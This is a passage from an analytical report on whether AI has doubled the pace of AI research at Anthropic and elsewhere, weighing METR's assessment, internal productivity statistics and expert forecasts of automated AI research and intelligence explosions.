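Whether the pace has doubled also matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the version that took effect in July. Anthropic passes a threshold if it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. Rodriguez says that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development.

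The company told investors in October that it might soon meet this definition. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks it already has. Her reading is reasonable, but METR assessed well-specified tasks, which are slightly different from the overall capabilities the policy refers to. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest earlier one, so the doubt about whether Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow applies here too.

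Anthropic had been close to a twofold acceleration for months. In its public August Risk Report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the factor below 2. METR read a private version that was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

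In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". This is surely right, because the margin of error runs from 1.3 to 3 and nobody can tell 1.97 from 2.03. If a policy depends on that difference, whoever chooses the method effectively makes the decision.

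Anthropic had relied on even weaker evidence in an earlier Risk Report. In that February report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because it had too few participants, unhelpful framing and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR still accepted the conclusion, mostly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. It added that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it, a pattern METR later thought it saw.

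### Who writes the code

The best-known internal statistics are about code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

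The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the research. If an engineer spends a morning deciding what a program should do and then has Claude write all 500 lines, the engineer has still done most of the thinking. Anthropic also reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, so review has become a bottleneck.

In a July note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate what writing eight times as much code implies about research output. Assuming each line was as useful and concise as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output in every economic model he tried. Kwa stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

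Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half on other work, and each piece of research needs both in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, she could spend the whole day on the other work and finish twice as much research, using twice as much code. She would have no use for eight times as much. So if the extra code is useful, she must be able to replace some of the other work with it, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. If research output rose with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code would yield about 2.8 times the research.

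The weak point is the assumption that the extra lines of code are equally useful. In a discussion of Kwa's note, a reader described how a team can test more product ideas when code takes less effort to write, yet still find good ones about as often as before. An example from Anthropic could support either side. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were evidently useful, but nobody had planned to spend four years on them, so they were probably not worth that much of an engineer's time.

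### Who leads the research

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index is meant to measure research more directly, by estimating the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index could also change if the models judged such work differently.

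Even if the ratings are accurate, the index doesn't measure speed. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with the other 74 per cent. It could be smaller if Claude leads many projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

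The quality of Claude's decisions matters more for premise 4, that AI will master AI research. Anthropic tested this with records of its researchers' sessions from January to March. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

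The researchers had made poor choices at these moments, so their choices were easy to improve on. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If one decision in ten is poor, a model with these success rates would improve on the researcher's choice in about 24 per cent of all cases. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent suggests that research judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude's judgement is as good as that of the people it works with.

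Anthropic also has a Claude model judge whether working sessions succeed. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May. The company warns that changes in what people ask for can affect the rate in the short term. The rate would also rise if employees got better at choosing which open-ended tasks to give Claude.

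### Twelvefold people in a twofold company

Staff estimates are the most dramatic internal figures. In March, 130 people in Anthropic's research teams reported a median fourfold rise in output with Mythos Preview. By October, users of the best internal model put the factor at about 12 in informal polls on the company's chat system. According to The Indian Express, that was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

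METR regards these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. Another reason for caution is METR's earlier trial, in which programmers felt faster while AI slowed them down. Even if the answers were accurate, Anthropic as a whole would not necessarily work 12 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55 per cent of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, total speed rises 1.7-fold, and if it makes that 55 per cent 12 times as fast, total speed only doubles. The reported gain could therefore triple, as it did between March and October, while the company's overall pace rose by less than a fifth.

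Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for claims that AI multiplies productivity. By its definition, AI speeds up Anthropic's labour fourfold if the company would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which it had no AI assistance but its technical employees got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The author considers a speedup that large very unlikely and would expect advanced AI much sooner if it turned out to be real.

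People may also be answering a different question from the one they are asked. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, not how much longer their tasks would have taken without it. The two answers can differ a lot. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken her ten hours by hand. She has worked ten times faster, but if she would never have spent more than two hours on such a chart, the gain in value is at most twofold. The highest gain that workers typically reported was about twofold, far below the figures from Anthropic's polls. However, the two groups differ, and Anthropic's employees were using models that nobody else had.

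### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern is based on its own measurements. The company's definition requires success on only some of the tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, so a system can meet it while failing at many shorter tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at about two thirds of real research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

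Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that the length of the real research tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time has stayed flat. If he is right, AI has not become noticeably more dependable on OpenAI's everyday research, even if its best results have improved. The trend may only reflect harder assignments, which OpenAI could check by running old and new models on the same sample of real tasks.

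OpenAI's overall pace shows little sign of having doubled. It reported a gain of 16.4 points a year on its own version of the Epoch index, close to the industry's earlier rate of about 15. Anthropic's figure of 29 points is on a different scale and includes models that had only just finished training, so the gap between the companies may partly reflect these differences in measurement. Still, what METR found at Anthropic may not be happening everywhere.

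In late November, OpenAI also published how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time and urged other companies to do the same, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (thezvi). Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss. A perplexity of seven means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. OpenAI suggested using the measure to monitor the industry's speed. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it covers only pretraining, and companies would have to test their models on the same text, divided into tokens the same way, for their results to be comparable.

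### Who gains from the numbers

METR published its assessment two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in what observers expected to be one of the largest stock market listings ever. Anthropic had a reason to welcome the result, because investors are drawn to a company that appears close to self-improving AI. But it also had reasons to prefer a lower figure, because crossing the threshold in its own policy brings obligations and attracts regulators' attention. The cautious wording in August fits the second motive better.

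McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. Both reasons may be sincere, but they apply to the same details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence Anthropic removed for safety. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material.

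METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it accepts free use of their models and needs their permission to see anything confidential. A company might not invite back an evaluator that offended it. METR still criticised both Risk Reports, which suggests that this risk hasn't silenced it.

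A separate arrangement from October gives METR more independence. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. They may publish without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited kinds of information, but these include certain details of how its models are built, which could help explain a speed-up.

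Critics apply the same suspicion to Anthropic's promises to slow down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the wait. The newsletter also found the delay listed among the risks to investors in the company's October filing. It concedes that some delay probably occurred, given the legal risk of a false filing.

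If Anthropic keeps to these plans, its scores will become harder to interpret, because a late training run and a two-week wait after each new model could flatten the AECI curve in 2027 even if AI is contributing more to research than ever.

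## Expert surveys and dated forecasts

METR's data from Anthropic end in October 2026, so any date for AI passing the best humans is a forecast. The forecasts differ by decades. In spring 2026, the median expert on a large panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. In November, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, predicted that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. Much of this gap is real disagreement, but some comes from the wording of the questions.

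### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers that a panel of experts and a separate group of superforecasters gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The experts are computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The superforecasters did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments on world politics. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

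The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The headline date is too early because it is conditional. The experts gave the condition an 80 per cent chance of being met, so their numbers imply only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and even odds around 2057. The definition of AGI pushes the date later, because AI that lagged behind good professionals in a single occupation would not qualify. AI could take over AI research long before it met this standard, so 2050 is not a forecast for premise 4. The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, twenty years before their date for AGI.

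Respondents to the question are also predicting what panellists will agree on, which is not quite the same as predicting what will be true. Someone who expects 20 per cent of panellists to choose a scenario need not think the scenario has a 20 per cent chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented answers to a question of this kind as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, an error the institute later corrected.

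Wording had an even larger effect in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which asked 2,778 AI researchers in October. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, and nothing the researchers know about AI can justify putting it 69 years later. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

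METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, examined the effects of AI speeding up AI research, a subject closer to premise 5. At the time, METR wrote that if recent trends continued, agents might match human researchers at months-long projects "in under a decade". By September 2026, some extrapolations put this milestone in mid-2028.

### Extrapolating to an automated coder

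The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that this timing was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

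The group's forecasts now start with an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, based their preferred method on uplift, here the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the part of uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is *U* today and an automated coder corresponds to *V*, the wait is

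doubling time × log₂((*V* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. In April, his median from the group's full model was mid-2028, down from late 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Nobody knows these inputs well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, and starting from that value would push the date to 2030. The doubling time relies on reports from Anthropic's staff, whose stated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the 1.25 figure came from a group selected for heavy use of Claude Code, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

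The group also extrapolated from METR's time horizons and from the leading company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the forecasters chose each method's inputs by judgement and concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead thought his version of the model was too confident, so he lowered its 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

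An earlier version was more sensitive to its assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used 8 parameters instead of 33. Its author found that changing one of the 33, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Relying on uplift reduces that problem but makes the forecast depend on people's impressions of their own productivity.

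The group also grades its scenario against events. In August it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that at 75 per cent the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario put Chinese models six months behind American ones, close to the measured seven. But the group had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects, which has not happened, and that the public would pay more attention to AI than it does. Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. The group had expected some gap between benchmarks and real work.

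### Revisions after METR's report

Five days after METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published much earlier forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, whereas Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. Once such a researcher exists, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

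They revised their forecasts sharply because METR's report surprised them. They read it as showing that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that happening by November. The table shows when each method now predicts a superhuman researcher.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
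| Straight-line growth in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of uplift | mid-2028 |

The dates in these five rows are less independent than they appear, because the methods draw heavily on information from one company. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's richer data, published after the revision, point to a much smaller speed-up at OpenAI. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If higher spending caused the speed-up, it would be weak evidence that automated researchers will arrive within a year.

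The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause that delayed the milestones would not prove them wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with the direction of the revision, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not.

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a testable claim and gave it about a 6 per cent chance. If no such system exists by then, the 6 per cent forecast will have been more accurate than Anthropic's, but a single miss would be only weak evidence that 6 per cent was a better estimate than 30 per cent.

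### A joint paper from rivals

In September, Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and 17 others signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They expect AI to do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. If that sets off an intelligence explosion, which they define as years of progress compressed into months or less, the benefits and dangers of AI would arrive much sooner. They think the feedback from AI improving AI is not yet strong enough to cause an explosion but is probably getting close.

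Their most specific date is mid-2028, when "some tentative extrapolations" of METR's time horizons reach projects that take a person several months. The date depends on the assumed doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every 89 days from there, it reaches three months of working time (about 500 hours) in mid-2027. If it doubles every 131 days, it reaches that length in early 2028, and if every 196 days, at the end of 2028. Mid-2028 is therefore a fairly cautious reading of recent trends, at least for the kind of task METR measures.

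Chan and colleagues list the familiar frictions of diminishing returns to research, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as training runs of three months or more. They quantify only the diminishing returns. In Jones's model, fully automated research accelerates if the ratio of λ (the gain from extra researchers) to β (the growing difficulty of finding ideas) is above 1. Ho and Whitfill earlier estimated this ratio at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

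That result is uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for the ratio extends below 1, and the explosion would not happen with a ratio below 1. The calculation also uses an average λ of 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although Jones's model caps λ at 1. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio stays the same, the explosion still happens, but the year and a half becomes about two years.

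Chan and colleagues propose three policy priorities that governments can pursue before this is settled. First, governments should track automated AI research, for example by requiring companies to report standard measures and admit outside auditors. Second, they should develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, such as limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period and methods of checking compliance with international agreements. Third, they should prepare to adapt, with emergency plans, faster institutions and safeguards against anyone using AI to seize power. The paper calls for doing this in advance because an explosion would outpace normal lawmaking.

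### Forecasts that came too late or too early

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI test scores. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best model to score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had together already solved three. In spring 2026, experts expected METR's 80 per cent horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3.1 hours.

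Another forecast may also have been too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics. Mother Jones reported that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed in November 2026 to have proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. If the proof is correct, it came 14 years before the forecast's deadline.

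Some predictions of AI progress have been too early. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was under four hours.

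Kokotajlo's 2021 essay forecasting the years to 2026 erred in both directions. It put American limits on chip exports to China about two years too late and AI's victory over humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years too late. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that never came. Astral Codex Ten still lavishly praised the essay's overall picture, though the blog's author had helped write *AI 2027*.

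Experts who predicted test scores years too late have not necessarily done the same for superintelligence, because a date for superintelligence depends on guesses about both when AI will pass the tests and how much will still be missing when it does. Suppose someone expects AI to pass a coding test in 2030 and to match the best researchers in 2045, but AI passes the test in 2026. The second date moves to 2041 if the remaining work still takes 15 years after the test is passed. It stays at 2045 if that work was under way in parallel and was always going to take until then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted 2025 test scores about equally well. Those scores therefore gave little reason to trust either group's date.

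### Who makes the forecasts

Researchers who publish at leading conferences know the field, but many work on other kinds of AI and few see unreleased models. The institute's panel is broader, which helps with questions about the economy, but its members are on average even further from the laboratories. The panel's median also doesn't show how much the forecasts vary. Karger and colleagues found that about half of this variation came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

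People inside the laboratories have the best information but also a commercial interest in the forecasts. The Economist, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims had "at least one eye on marketing". It is harder to explain as marketing why Pachocki and Clark signed a paper that asks for more oversight.

The forecasters with the earliest dates mostly come from a small community that took up AI safety because its members already thought the danger was serious. They read each other's work, so when several of them change their dates after the same METR report, the changes are closer to one revision than to several independent ones. Mother Jones notes that two of the most quoted, Ajeya Cotra of METR and OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, are married. METR disclosed that one co-author of the Anthropic assessment had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic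 during the project. METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw.

Superforecasters have less at stake in either direction. But they earned the title by forecasting questions that usually resolved within months or a few years, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047.
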